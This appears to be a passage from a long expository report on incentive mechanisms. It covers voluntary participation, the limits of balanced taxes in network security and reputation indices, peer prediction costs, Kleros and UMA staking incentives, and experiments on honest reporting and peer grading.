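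## When participants can stay out

A genuine new seller may prefer not to join if it owes its own charges but collects almost nothing from other sellers' charges. Its choice depends on what it would get by staying out. Under individual rationality, this outside option is usually what the seller would get if the mechanism didn't exist, while under voluntary participation it is what the seller would get if it alone stayed out, including any benefit from the mechanism.

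The two conditions coincide if the operator can stop outsiders from benefiting. A mobile network, for example, can refuse to allocate transmission power to a phone that hasn't joined. But anyone can read indices on an open website, including buyers who never submit a report. Such a buyer may be much better off than if the indices didn't exist, and still see no reason to contribute to them.

Saijo and Yamato (2008), in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, consider two people who have 3 and 4 units of money and can spend some of it on a public good. If $y$ is the total spent, the first person's utility is her remaining money plus $2\ln y$, and the second's is his remaining money plus $3\ln y$. At Lindahl prices, which the Externality mechanism produces in equilibrium, they contribute 2 and 3 units.

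| | Person 1's utility | Person 2's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both join | 4.22 | 5.83 |
| This person alone stays out | 5.20 | 6.08 |
| Nobody joins | −∞ | −∞ |

The mechanism is individually rational, because both people are far better off than with no public good. But each would rather stay out, keep their money and use what the other provides. Saijo and Yamato prove that every mechanism with Lindahl prices has this problem when utilities have this form, whatever the parameter values.

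In a group of $n$ identical people, each contributes $\beta$ and values an amount $y$ of the good at $\beta \ln y$. A person who expects $m$ others to continue without her gains by contributing only if $\beta\ln(n/m) > \beta$, or $m < n/e \approx 0.37n$. In a group of ten, she joins only if she expects at least six of the other nine to leave if she does. In a group of 100, the threshold is 63 of the other 99. Saijo and Yamato mention that people cooperated in their experiments with a related mechanism, apparently out of spite towards free riders. Their theory doesn't explain this cooperation.

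Even individual rationality, which requires that no one end up worse off than without the public good, can be hard to secure. According to *The Walker-Groves-Ledyard Mechanism*, no public-goods mechanism can be efficient, individually rational and stable if each participant sends only one number. A mechanism is stable if participants who keep adjusting their messages reach the equilibrium. Mark Walker's mechanism isn't stable, and Theodore Groves and John Ledyard's leaves some people worse off. The paper combines the two tax rules into one that is stable and always balances the budget. The combined rule causes fewer such losses on average but can't eliminate them.

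### Two mechanisms for computer security

Naghizadeh and Liu study voluntary participation among computer networks whose security spending also protects their neighbours. User $i$'s cost $g_i(\mathbf x)$ is its expected loss from attacks, which falls as any user invests more, plus its own investment. The efficient investments $\mathbf x^*$ minimise the sum of these costs.

If user $i$ leaves, the others choose the investments that minimise their combined cost, and user $i$ chooses the one that minimises its own cost. Naghizadeh and Liu call the result, $\hat{\mathbf x}^i$, an exit equilibrium. The most that user $i$ will pay to join is its cost in the exit equilibrium minus its cost under efficient investment.

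The Pivotal mechanism is their version of the Clarke tax. Each user pays the others' total cost when it joins, minus their total cost when it leaves. With this tax, user $i$'s total outlay is

$$\sum_j g_j(\mathbf x^*)-\sum_{j\neq i}g_j(\hat{\mathbf x}^i)\;\le\;\sum_j g_j(\hat{\mathbf x}^i)-\sum_{j\neq i}g_j(\hat{\mathbf x}^i)=g_i(\hat{\mathbf x}^i).$$

The inequality holds because the investments $\mathbf x^*$ minimize total cost. Joining therefore never costs a user more than leaving. But the tax is often negative, since users who protect others receive money, and other users may not pay enough to cover these payments.

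The Externality mechanism's charges cancel around a ring, but the mechanism does not account for what users could get by leaving.

### A network in which no tax works

Naghizadeh and Liu prove that no tax mechanism can guarantee efficient investment and voluntary participation without a deficit in every security problem. One of their counterexamples is a star network, in which a central user, the root, is connected to $N-1$ leaves. The root's investment protects everyone, while a leaf's investment protects only that leaf and the root. Each unit of investment costs $c<1$, and a user protected by a total investment of $z$ has an expected loss of $e^{-z}$.

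It is efficient for the root to do all the investing. Its investment reduces the combined loss of all $N$ users at the marginal rate $Ne^{-x_1}$, so the root should invest until this rate equals $c$, which gives $x_1^*=\ln(N/c)$. Each user then has an expected loss of $c/N$.

If the root leaves, it considers only its own loss and invests $\ln(1/c)$. Its cost outside is $c+c\ln(1/c)$, compared with $c/N+c\ln(N/c)$ inside, so it joins only if

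$$t_1\le c\left(1-\tfrac1N-\ln N\right).$$

If a leaf leaves, the root invests for the remaining $N-1$ users, and the leaf's expected loss rises only from $c/N$ to $c/(N-1)$. Each leaf will therefore pay at most $\frac{c}{N-1}-\frac cN$, and all the leaves together at most $c/N$. Adding the root's limit gives

$$\sum_i t_i\le c(1-\ln N).$$

The right-hand side is negative when $N$ exceeds $e\approx2.72$, so there is a deficit from three users on. With ten users and $c=0.1$, the numbers are:

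| | Root | Each leaf | All ten users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost if everyone joins, before tax | 0.470 | 0.010 | 0.560 |
| Cost with no mechanism | 0.330 | 0.100 | 1.230 |
| Cost of leaving alone | 0.330 | 0.011 | – |
| Highest tax under individual rationality | −0.140 | 0.090 | 0.670 |
| Highest tax under voluntary participation | −0.140 | 0.001 | −0.130 |

The mechanism would save the group 0.67, and the root needs only 0.14 of that as compensation. The leaves could easily pay this if the alternative were no mechanism. But a leaf that opts out alone keeps nearly all the protection, so it will pay almost nothing to stay in. The Externality mechanism would charge each leaf 0.046, about 40 times what it would accept. The Pivotal mechanism would keep everyone in, but it would pay the root 0.81 and collect less than 0.01 from the leaves.

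The calculation assumes that a root that leaves continues to invest. In another exit equilibrium, each leaf protects itself and the root benefits for free, but then the root demands even more to stay and the deficit grows. With three users, however, the result depends on who invests after a leaf leaves. If the remaining leaf invests instead of the root, the leaf that left must protect itself, and it would have paid enough to cover the deficit. With four or more users, it is always cheaper for the root to invest.

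### Where all the goals are met

The other counterexample approximates a network that is only as secure as its least protected user. User $i$'s expected loss is $\left(\sum_j e^{-\rho x_j}\right)^{1/\rho}$, where a larger $\rho$ gives a closer approximation. Every mechanism then runs a deficit if

$$N>e^{\rho}2^{1-\rho}.$$

That means three or more users for $\rho=1$, ten or more for $\rho=5$, and 44 or more for $\rho=10$. Leaving raises a user's expected loss from $c$ to $2c$, but it also lets the user invest less, and that saving grows with the number of users. Below the threshold, the Externality mechanism meets every goal. All the users are alike, so its equilibrium taxes are zero and nobody gains by leaving. The Pivotal mechanism runs a deficit both below and above the threshold.

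Naghizadeh and Liu also ran simulations in which a user's expected loss is $e^{-z}$ and $z$ is a weighted sum of everyone's investments. Unless stated otherwise, each investment has a weight of 1.

| What varies | Settings | Pivotal mechanism | Externality mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $a>1$ on a user's own investment | Six users with $a=10$ and falling $c$; six users with $c=1$ and rising $a$; $a=6$, $c=1$ and a growing group | Always a deficit | Users always prefer to leave |
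| Eight self-reliant users (own weight 1 to 10), two dependent users (own weight 0.1) | $c=0.05$ | Surplus | Dependent users join; self-reliant users join only if they would still invest after leaving |
| The same, but with an own weight of 0.9 for the dependent users | $c=0.05$ | Deficit | Dependent users leave |
| One dominant user, whose investment has a weight of 1 to 15 for everyone | Ten users, $c=0.45$ | Always a deficit | Everyone except the dominant user prefers to leave |

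In the first set of simulations, both mechanisms come closer to their goals as users depend less on one another. But independent users already invest nearly the right amount, so a mechanism has less to improve. In the last set, when the dominant user's weight is 5, the Externality mechanism charges every other user 0.042. If one of these other users left, their expected loss would rise only from 0.009 to 0.010.

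The dependent users with an own weight of 0.1 are the easiest to tax. A dependent user that leaves may have to protect itself, which would take an investment of 6.9 and still leave it with an expected loss of 0.5. The self-reliant users would keep investing after leaving if their own weight is above about 3.8. At a weight of 5, for example, all ten users would join the Externality mechanism, and the dependent users would pay the others to invest.

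Both mechanisms can also succeed when users depend more on others' investments than on their own. Suppose there are three users, an own weight of 0.5 and $c=0.05$. Each user's cost is 0.146 with no mechanism and 0.098 if everyone joins. If one user leaves, three exit equilibria are possible:

| Who invests after one user leaves | Cost to the user who left | Cost to each of the others | Pivotal budget |
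|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two who stayed | 0.011 | 0.147 | −0.29 |
| All three | 0.234 | 0.057 | 0.24 |
| Only the user who left | 0.330 | 0.010 | 0.53 |

If users expect the equilibrium in the first row, leaving is very attractive and neither mechanism meets all the goals. If they expect either of the others, leaving is worse for a user than joining, and both mechanisms succeed. Whether the two dependent users' taxes succeed also depends on which exit equilibrium users expect, because there is always one in which a dependent user who leaves invests nothing. Naghizadeh and Liu suggest that users who deal with one another repeatedly could punish anyone who leaves by choosing an equilibrium that is bad for that user.

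The impossibility result therefore rules out only a mechanism that works in every network. An operator that knows how its users depend on one another may still find taxes that work for its own network.

### How far this applies to reputation

Naghizadeh and Liu say that their result extends to other public goods from which nobody can be excluded, and published indices are such goods. But the star network is impossible to finance because the root bears a cost for everyone else's benefit, whereas an honest self-report may cost a participant nothing.

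In Absolute Scoring with only truth types, equally precise observations and indices that anyone can read, someone who stays out sees exact indices for all the others. Someone who joins sees the same indices and pays an expected tax of zero. A truth type is therefore indifferent between joining and staying out. The mechanism is still individually rational, but even a small cost of preparing a report is enough to keep a truth type out. If everyone reasons like this, there will be no indices to read.

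The conflict is more severe when information is expensive. *The Market for Evaluations* (Avery, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 1999) studies people who try a product and tell later consumers whether it is any good. It looks for prices that produce the efficient number of evaluations in the efficient order. Such prices can guarantee any two of the following properties, but not all three: a balanced budget, equal treatment of everyone who takes the same action, and voluntary participation.

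Suppose one person must be paid at least 1 to review a product, another must be paid at least 5, and a third values the two reviews at 7, but only if both are available. Separate payments of 1 and 5 total 6, which the third person will pay. If the payments must be equal, the operator has to pay each reviewer 5 to get both reviews, and the third person won't pay 10. Paying each reviewer 3.5 would keep the total at 7, but the reviewer who needs 5 would stay out.

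### Truth types among image types

Naghizadeh and Liu examine participation in Absolute Scoring when some participants are image types. They assume that outsiders can't read the indices and must rely on their own observations. Of the $K$ participants, $I$ are image types with $g_i(x)=x$. The truth types have $f_i(x)=x^2$, everyone's observations have variance $\sigma^2$, and the charge is the plain squared gap ($c=1$).

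A truth type that stays out has an expected loss of $\sigma^2$ for each of the other $K-1$ participants, or $(K-1)\sigma^2$ in all. If it joins, the honest participants' indices are exact, but each image type overstates its quality by up to 0.5, which causes a loss of up to 0.25. The truth type also receives part of what the image types pay for exaggerating, worth $I/(4(K-1))$. Its payoff from joining is therefore

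$$-\frac I4+\frac{I}{4(K-1)}=-\frac I4\cdot\frac{K-2}{K-1}.$$

It joins if this is at least $-(K-1)\sigma^2$. Writing $\rho=I/(K-1)$ for the share of image types, the condition is

$$\rho\le4\sigma^2\,\frac{K-1}{K-2}.$$

The fraction on the right is always above 1, so $\rho<4\sigma^2$ is sufficient.

The operator has a different threshold. If it publishes its own observations, the average error per participant is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma$. With Absolute Scoring, only the image types' indices are wrong, by at most 0.5 each, so the total error is at most $I/2$. This is lower than $K\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma$ whenever

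$$\rho<2\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma.$$

For $\sigma=0.2$, truth types are sure to join if image types make up less than 16%, and accuracy is sure to improve if they make up less than 32%. With 51 participants, a truth type that stays out expects to lose 2.00. If there are eight image types, it loses 1.96 by joining, so it joins. If there are 12, it would lose 2.94, so it stays out, even though the operator's total error would fall from 8.1 to at most 6. The thresholds differ because the operator adds errors up while the truth type squares them, so one error of 0.5 counts as much to the truth type as six typical observation errors. When truth types leave, the share of image types among the rest rises, which gives the remaining truth types even less reason to stay.

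These conditions are conservative. An image type with a quality of 0.9 can overstate it by only 0.1, causing a loss of 0.01 instead of 0.25. The calculation also assumes that truth types take every index at face value, but a truth type that recognised the image types could discount their scores or rely on its own observations. The operator can also raise the charge by a factor of $c$, which makes the participation threshold $4c^2\sigma^2$. With $\sigma=0.2$ and $c=2.5$, truth types will join regardless of the number of image types, but accuracy is certain to improve only if image types make up less than 80%.

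Making the indices public changes the result, because a truth type then suffers from the image types' exaggeration whether or not it joins, but only participants receive the rebates. A truth type therefore gains $\rho/4$ on average by joining, or 0.04 if 16% of the others are image types.

### Do high-quality image types stay out?

An image type must also decide whether to join. Naghizadeh and Liu assume that the operator publishes its own observation of anyone who stays out, so an outsider of quality $r$ has an average index of $r$. They conclude in the 2013 preprint that image types of quality 0.5 or less always join, while those of higher quality join only if the share of truth types is at most $4(1-r)$. A seller of quality 0.9 would stay out if truth types made up more than 40% of the other participants.

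This conclusion is wrong, because it charges every image type 0.25 for exaggerating. A seller with a quality of 0.9 can't report more than 1, so its expected charge for exaggerating is only $0.1^2=0.01$. It gains 0.1 from the higher index and is 0.09 better off by joining, even without any money from other image types. In general, an image type with a quality above 0.5 gains at least

$$(1-r)-(1-r)^2=r(1-r),$$

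which is never negative.

A simpler argument shows that, for any concave $g_i$, an image type loses nothing on average by joining. It can always join and report honestly, which gives it an index of exactly $r$. It likes this at least as much as an uncertain index that averages $r$. Its expected tax is then zero or negative, because the other participants owe at least as much on average as it does. It exaggerates only if it prefers the result to that of honest reporting.

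The argument fails if the operator observes this participant less precisely than the others, or if the participant dislikes uncertain payments. It also depends on what happens to outsiders. Suppose the operator publishes nothing about them and buyers assume that an unrated seller has an average quality of 0.7. A seller with a quality of 0.3 can get an index of 0.8 by joining, but the expected charge for exaggerating is 0.25, which leaves it with 0.55. It therefore prefers to remain unrated unless there are enough other image types to pay it large rebates. Low-quality participants, rather than high-quality ones, are then the most likely to stay out.

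### Paying for raters' effort

Balanced peer prediction, in which each rater pays another rater's score, doesn't guarantee participation either, because, as Miller and colleagues point out, less precise raters lose on average.

Suppose that one rater in their two-type example is half as informative as the others, with a good experience 75% of the time for a high-quality product and 55% for a low-quality one, instead of 85% and 45%. Even if it reports honestly and the operator accounts for its lower precision, its logarithmic score averages −0.644, while a precise rater scored against another precise rater averages −0.632. The imprecise rater therefore loses about 0.01 per round if its payment is its own score minus that of such a precise rater. A precise rater scored against the imprecise one also averages −0.644, so an operator that always used the same pairs would penalise the precise rater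 for the other's poor observations.

Getting raters to examine the product is a more serious problem. A rater who doesn't examine it does best to report a good experience, which earns an average score of −0.656 if the others are honest. Examining the product raises this average by only 0.024, to −0.632. If an examination costs 1, the operator must multiply all the scores by about 42 to make it worthwhile. An honest rater whose neighbour had a different experience could then owe 26 in a single round.

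Scaling makes effort the best choice for raters who have already joined, but it doesn't pay them for it. If the payments $p_i$ sum to zero and each rater's examination costs $c_i>0$, the raters' combined payoff is

$$\sum_i(p_i-c_i)=-\sum_i c_i<0.$$

If no money comes from outside the group, at least one rater must expect to lose, and if the raters are all alike, each expects to lose exactly the cost of its effort. Redistributing the scores cannot change this. Raters will then join only if they get something else from taking part, such as better information than outsiders have.

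Without balanced settlements, the operator can cover the cost by adding a fixed amount to every score. Miller and colleagues note that it can choose this amount to satisfy the ex ante, interim or ex post version of the participation condition. With the scores multiplied by 42 and an examination cost of 1, the amounts are:

| Each rater covers its cost | Fixed amount added to each score | Operator's average cost per rater |
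|---|---|---|
| On average, before observing | 27.6 | 1.0 |
| On average, after either observation | 30.0 | 3.5 |
| In every case | 53.2 | 26.7 |

The operator has to pay at least 1. Anything it pays beyond that protects raters from bad news or bad luck, and this extra amount becomes very large if no honest rater may ever lose money.

### Bonds, entry fees, exclusion and subsidies

A bond stops raters from leaving when they learn they owe money. The operator collects it before anyone reports and returns it with the rater's net payment added or subtracted. Miller and colleagues set the bond equal to the lowest possible score, which is 52 in the example. This is more than enough, since a rater in a ring of three can't lose more than 38. After the reports arrive, the operator only has to pay money out.

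A bond can't attract a rater who expects to lose money by taking part. It may also discourage people who can't spare 52 for a while, even though they would probably get most of it back.

An entry fee can compensate raters for their effort if someone else pays it. In the example, the three raters need 3 in total. If 100 readers each pay 0.03, the raters break even and the budget balances when the readers are included. If the raters paid the fee themselves, the operator would only be returning their own money. Even though the fee is small, each reader would prefer to let the other 99 pay, so it works only if the operator can exclude readers who don't pay.

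If an operator shows indices only to participants, voluntary participation becomes individual rationality again, provided members don't pass the indices on. This suits truth types, who join to read, but it can hurt image types, who want as many people as possible to see their scores. Refusing to list anyone who stays out is a better threat for image types. Miller and colleagues also suggest excluding raters from future rounds if they refuse to settle a debt. A rater who owes 26 will pay only if future membership is worth more than that, so the threat is weak against someone who takes part only once.

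The operator could also threaten to cancel the whole mechanism if anyone stays out. In the star network, a leaf that believed this threat would pay up to 0.09 instead of 0.001, which is more than enough to compensate the root. But if a leaf did stay out, the other nine users would still be better off continuing without it. They would want the operator not to carry out the threat, and a leaf that foresees this will stay out.

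If exclusion isn't possible, an outside subsidy can cover the gap. In the star network the subsidy must be at least 0.13, while the users save 0.67 in total, so a government or industry body that cares about all of them could find it worthwhile. A government would probably raise the money through compulsory taxes, so people would still have to contribute, though not directly to the mechanism.

A subsidy for raters has to be designed more carefully. Suppose the operator keeps the balanced settlements and pays every rater a fixed 1 for the effort of examining the product. Honest raters break even. But if all the raters agree to report a good experience without examining the product, their settlements still cancel and each keeps the whole payment.

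## How taxes are collected in practice and what tests show

Under any tax formula, the operator has to collect money from people who may not want to pay. Naghizadeh and Liu suggest that an online marketplace add the tax to a participant's transaction charges and pay out negative taxes as credits. The marketplace already handles these payments, and because the budget balances, it keeps none of the tax.

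The surcharge should be a fixed sum. Suppose a seller owes 5 and usually sells goods worth 1,000 a month. If the site adds half a percentage point to the seller's commission and sales fall to 600, it collects only 3 and must find the other 2 elsewhere to pay the credits it has promised.

Computer networks have no such shared fund. Naghizadeh and Liu propose that networks charge one another a premium for access to content, or build the tax into their peering terms, the conditions under which two networks exchange traffic. Cash premiums can still balance if someone works out who should pay whom. Concessions in peering terms are harder to measure, because the two networks may value them differently. If one network gives up capacity worth 10 to itself but only 4 to the recipient, the taxes may balance in the accounts but not in actual value.

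### Points and deposits

A website can also charge in points. It can deduct them without anyone's consent because they exist only in its own records, and it can create more to cover a deficit. But points are worth only what users can get with them, such as a higher rank or early access to tasks. Suppose users earn 20 points a month and lose 5 for an inaccurate report. If the site raises monthly earnings to 200 and leaves the fine at 5, the fine falls from a quarter of a month's earnings to a fortieth. Raising all fines and prices tenfold would restore the incentive, but points saved earlier would buy a tenth as much.

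Exact balance avoids this inflation because every point the site takes from one user goes to another. But users who start with no points have none to lose, and those who fall into debt can abandon their accounts and open new ones.

If no participant may ever pay a net amount, every tax $t_i$ must be zero or negative. If the taxes must also sum to zero, each must be exactly zero, which leaves no incentive. An operator can avoid this by paying all the rewards from outside funds. Alternatively, it can take deposits in advance, like the bonds in peer prediction, so that nobody owes anything after reporting, but some people will still get back less than they put in.

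### Kleros

Kleros is a court for online disputes that runs on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers. Would-be jurors choose a specialised sub-court and stake the platform's token, PNK, by locking it up as a deposit (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). The more they stake, the more likely they are to be selected. A juror is "coherent" if their vote matches the final ruling, which may come from a later jury after an appeal.

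In Kleros, the parties pay a fee for each juror in advance. According to George, in *Parameterization for Kleros courts*, the coherent jurors in each round share these fees, and the others lose part of their stake. Kleros also penalises jurors who miss the deadline. Suppose a case has three jurors, the fee is 10 per juror, and each juror has PNK worth 40 at risk.

| Coherent jurors | Juror 1 | Juror 2 | Juror 3 | Governor | Parties | Sum |
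|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | +10 | +10 | +10 | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| Two | +35 | +35 | −40 | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| One | +110 | −40 | −40 | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| None | −40 | −40 | −40 | +150 | −30 | 0 |

The case in the last row can occur when an appeal overturns a unanimous verdict. In the code for the second version of Kleros, as stored by Code Climate in September 2024, the fees and forfeits then go to the governor, the account that token holders control by voting. Nethermind's *Kleros 2.0* calls the case in the third row the "lone voice of reason" effect, because a juror who expects an appeal to overturn the others' verdict has a strong reason to dissent.

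Jurors as a group gain from the fees unless all of them are incoherent. *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros* therefore describes the court as a positive-sum game for jurors. The fees also pay jurors for their effort, which a balanced tax alone can't do.

George models a juror who makes an effort $e$ and agrees with the consensus with probability $p$, and a lazy juror who agrees with probability $t$. If the fee is $f$ and the stake at risk is $d$, the expected payoffs with three jurors work out as

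$$\text{careful: } f\left[1-(1-p)^3\right]-d(1-p)^3-e, \qquad \text{lazy: } \frac{t}{p}(f+d)\left[1-(1-p)^3\right]-d.$$

George estimates $p$ at 0.9 from past cases. The careful juror then earns almost exactly $f-e$, because gains and losses from forfeited stakes cancel on average. In one court, jurors ruled "reject" in 70% of 356 cases, so a lazy juror could reach $t=0.7$ by always voting to reject. To make this unprofitable, the stake at risk must be about 3.5 times the fee. With the amounts in the table, the lazy juror loses 1.15 per case, and a juror who votes at random between two options loses 12.25.

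Kleros also pays everyone who stakes tokens, whether or not they judge a case. Its *KIP-66* reports a payout of 6.36 million PNK for December 2025. The planned mint for 2026 was 110.2 million PNK, of which 33.9 million would reimburse the cooperative for excess payments in 2025 and 76.3 million, about 9% of the total supply, would cover the year ahead.

These payments show how an operator can issue too many tokens. The programme sets a target for the share of all PNK that holders should stake. If the actual share falls short, the next month's reward rises by the difference. In July 2025 the target was 47% and the actual share 31%, so the payout rose by 16% in August. At that pace it would double in less than five months. Kleros' *KIP-78* (2025) acknowledged that the formula was pushing up supply and that holders responded little to higher rewards once more than 30% of tokens were staked.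 It proposed cutting the September target from 49% to 33%, and the payouts then levelled off.

### UMA and a system that destroys deposits

UMA runs an oracle, a service that supplies blockchain programs with facts about the outside world. When someone disputes an answer, holders of the UMA token vote on it. Under the rules in UMA's *DVM 2.0*, a staker loses 0.1% of their stake for each wrong or missed vote. The correct voters share this money in proportion to their stakes, so the transfers balance exactly.

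The new tokens that UMA issues to all stakers are a much larger item. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* gives a rate of 0.155 UMA per second, or about 13,400 a day. At least 65% of all staked tokens must agree before a vote counts, so at most 35% can be wrong or missing. With 21.6 million tokens staked, stakers can forfeit at most 7,560 UMA on a single question. A staker who votes wrongly once loses about as much as they receive in new tokens in a day and a half.

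Holders who don't stake pay for these new tokens through dilution. *UMA Emissions Reduction*, by O'Reilly, Poettcker and Coleman, reported 84.6 million UMA in circulation, of which 21.6 million were staked. A year of new tokens at the present rate would raise the stakers' share of the total from 25.5% to 29.6%. O'Reilly and colleagues argued that the rewards were probably higher than necessary, and in March 2025 token holders voted to cut the rate from 0.18 to its present level.

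The way an operator issues tokens matters as well as the number issued. UMA's earlier system paid a fixed reward for every vote. OpenZeppelin (2022) noted that this gave people a reason to submit large numbers of unnecessary questions. The current system pays rewards per second instead.

Neither Kleros nor UMA destroys forfeits, but Lido, a service that pools people's cryptocurrency, does for one kind of penalty. The operators who run its validators, the computers that confirm blockchain transactions, must post a bond. If they don't pay the penalty in time, Lido permanently burns the amount it has locked. Lido's system is not a majority-vote court and doesn't penalize operators for disagreeing with one another, but it is an example of a forfeit that nobody receives.

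| | Kleros | UMA | Lido's burned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeits in | Fixed stake per incoherent or missing vote | 0.1% of stake per wrong or missed vote | Penalty plus a fixed fee |
| Forfeits out | To coherent jurors, or the governor if there are none | To correct voters | Burned |
| Fees to participants | Paid by the parties | None under the voter reward rules | None from this penalty |
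| New tokens | 6.36 million PNK in December 2025 | About 4.9 million UMA a year | None from this penalty |
| Overall | Forfeits usually balance; fees and new tokens subsidise jurors | Forfeits balance; new tokens subsidise stakers | Surplus, which Lido destroys |

Destroying a surplus removes any incentive to impose penalties just to collect them. Other token holders may still benefit indirectly if the remaining tokens become more valuable.

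### Agreement and truth

UMA tells voters that the correct vote is the one that matches the voters' consensus. This rule relies on a Schelling point, an answer people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. The truth is often the obvious candidate, but not the only one. Oxford Law Blogs points out that Kleros's incentives encourage jurors to think about how other jurors will vote.

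Suppose a Kleros juror has read the evidence and thinks the right vote is "accept", but believes each of the other two jurors has a 60% chance of voting "reject". With the amounts in the first table and no appeal, the juror expects to earn 14 by voting "reject" and 4 by voting "accept". The juror therefore has a financial incentive to vote against their own reading of the evidence.

Agreement rates don't show how often this happens. In the court where 70% of cases ended in rejection, 88.6% of votes over the first two rounds were coherent, so jurors were doing more than always voting to reject. They may have been reading the evidence, following one another, or relying on the same superficial clues. A count of coherent votes can't distinguish these explanations because no one has checked the rulings against an independent answer.

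Appeals help if the later jurors judge more carefully, and hidden votes make it harder to follow the crowd. Kleros' *May 2026* (2026) proposed a separate court with hidden voting, partly to see whether outcomes would change. UMA already hides votes until everyone has committed, but its FAQ directs voters to online channels where people discuss the disputes, so they can still coordinate.

### Honest reports without incentives

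Gao, Mao and colleagues tested whether people report honestly under peer prediction in *Trick or Treat* (2014). They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and told them a story about children collecting sweets at Halloween. There are two types of house, and the children visit one at random. At one type, 20% of the sweets are M&M's and the rest are gummy bears; at the other, 70% are M&M's. Each child secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown can't check the claim, and pays according to what all the children say.

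The main experiment had 1,988 players, who each took part in only one game. The groups using peer prediction had three or four members and played 20 or 30 rounds. Between rounds, players saw a summary of the others' reports but could not talk. Everyone received \$1 for taking part and a bonus equal to their average reward, which was between \$0.10 and \$1.50. The researchers compared four payment rules:

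| Rule | Pay if all are honest | Pay if all name the same sweet | Games ending in an uninformative agreement | Games ending in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players; M&M's pay most | \$0.91 | \$1.50 or \$1.20 | 46% on M&M's | 5% at most |
| Three players; both sweets pay equally | \$0.98 | \$1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Four players; unanimity is unstable | \$0.90 | \$0.80 | Under 5% | None |
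| Four players; unanimity pays little | \$0.50 | \$0.15 | Under 2% | None |

The last two rules compare each report with several others, as Jurca and Faltings proposed to counter collusion. This prevented most uninformative agreements, but it didn't make players honest. Many players seemed to choose almost at random under the third rule. A statistical model of the players' choices classified about 15% to 20% of them as honest throughout the game under the first, third and fourth rules.

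Another group received \$0.90 per round regardless of what they reported, and two-thirds of them were honest throughout. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) concludes that peer prediction reduced honesty by encouraging people to coordinate on false reports, when many would have told the truth without an incentive.

However, the experiment was unusually favourable to fixed pay. Players already knew which sweet they had received, so honesty required no effort. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, add that the instructions never told players that honesty was an equilibrium, though a real operator would want to tell them. Players on fixed pay also played alone and never saw other people's reports, so the difference in honesty may come partly from playing in a group. Gao and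 colleagues themselves suggest that peer prediction is better suited to tasks where honesty takes much more effort than strategic reporting.

They also describe a survey in which peer-based incentives seem to have helped. In 2012, John and colleagues surveyed psychologists anonymously about whether they had used questionable research practices. More admitted doing so under the Bayesian truth serum, a related payment method, than in a control group. This resembles a reputation self-report because the truthful answer was embarrassing.

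The Halloween experiment tested rewards rather than balanced taxes, since players could not lose money and the researchers paid whatever the rule required. The researchers could have balanced the first rule by subtracting another player's reward from each player's own. Net payments would then have ranged from −\$1.40 to \$1.40, and a deposit of \$1.40 would have covered the largest possible loss. This would have removed the extra money for agreeing on a false answer, but, as with balanced peer prediction in general, it would not have given the group a reason to prefer honesty. Kleros and UMA redistribute real losses, but neither provides a comparison with fixed pay or unbalanced rewards.

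### Peer grading

Radanovic (2016), in *Elicitation and Aggregation of Crowd Information*, tested peer-based rewards on students in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, a Swiss university. The students marked one another's answers in three quizzes and received bonus points that could improve their grades. Radanovic rotated three reward schemes among three groups of students, then compared the students' marks with those of the teaching assistants.

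One scheme gave every marker the full bonus, and another, "output agreement", paid for each mark that matched a randomly chosen peer's. The third, a version of the "robust peer truth serum", also paid for matches but gave more for unusual ones. If the most that output agreement pays for a mark is $B$, this scheme pays

$$\frac{B}{2x}$$

for a match, where $x$ is the share of all reports that gave the same mark. Students who all marked an answer as correct would receive only $B/2$ each. A matching mark that half the students gave would be worth $B$, and one that a quarter gave would be worth $2B$, subject to a cap on the total. The scheme therefore gives students less reason to choose the commonest mark without reading the answer.

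The first two quizzes showed no significant difference. For the third, Radanovic increased the number of partial solutions each student marked from four to ten:

| Scheme | Students | Wrong marks |
|---|---|---|
| Robust peer truth serum | 16 | 6.88% |
| Output agreement | 16 | 10.48% |
| Fixed bonus | 14 | 11.98% |

The peer truth serum's advantage was just significant over a fixed bonus ($p=0.0497$) and also significant over output agreement ($p=0.0255$). But Radanovic made three comparisons on this quiz, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Output agreement was not significantly better than a fixed bonus, which suggests that rewarding agreement alone did little. Like the Halloween experiment, this one tested only rewards, because Radanovic scaled the points so that students could not lose any.

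Radanovic also cites a 2011 experiment on Mechanical Turk in which workers screened résumés for a job. Paying them according to how well they agreed with a human resources expert significantly improved their accuracy. This payment rule is closer to Absolute Scoring than to peer prediction, because the benchmark came from outside the group. The experiment doesn't test the part of Absolute Scoring that returns each charge to the other participants.

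### How fairly scores measure graders

An incentive can work on average and still treat individuals unfairly. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, point out that an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as a B. To test whether mechanisms gave better graders higher scores, they ran simulations with artificial students and with data from four semesters of real peer grading. Most of the peer-prediction methods they tested measured grading quality poorly compared with simple alternatives. The methods that measured it best were also the easiest to manipulate. Adding a statistical model of how students grade made some methods both more accurate and harder to manipulate.

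In the two-type product example from peer prediction, a single score is weak evidence of a rater's effort. A rater who examines the product scores 0.024 more on average than one who always reports a good experience, but the standard deviation of a single score is 0.34 for the careful rater and 0.43 for the lazy one. If they each submit 50 independent reports, the careful rater has only about a 62% chance of having the higher total. Raising that chance to 90% would take roughly 840 reports each. Burrell and Schoenebeck note that students typically have around ten assignments in a course and grade three to six submissions for each.

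Balancing the budget makes this worse, because each rater's net payment also depends on another rater's score. If each rater is paid their own score minus the score of an unrelated honest rater, the careful rater's chance of finishing ahead after 50 reports falls to about 59%. An operator that wants to evaluate raters should therefore use their original scores, not their balanced payments.

In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes simulated several mechanisms on three million peer assessments from the online course platform edX, examining how much scores varied and how strongly each mechanism rewarded effort. According to Burrell and Schoenebeck, Shnayder and Parkes also found that real assessments are likely to violate some of the theory's assumptions, especially when graders can choose among many marks.

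### Getting effort from a small budget

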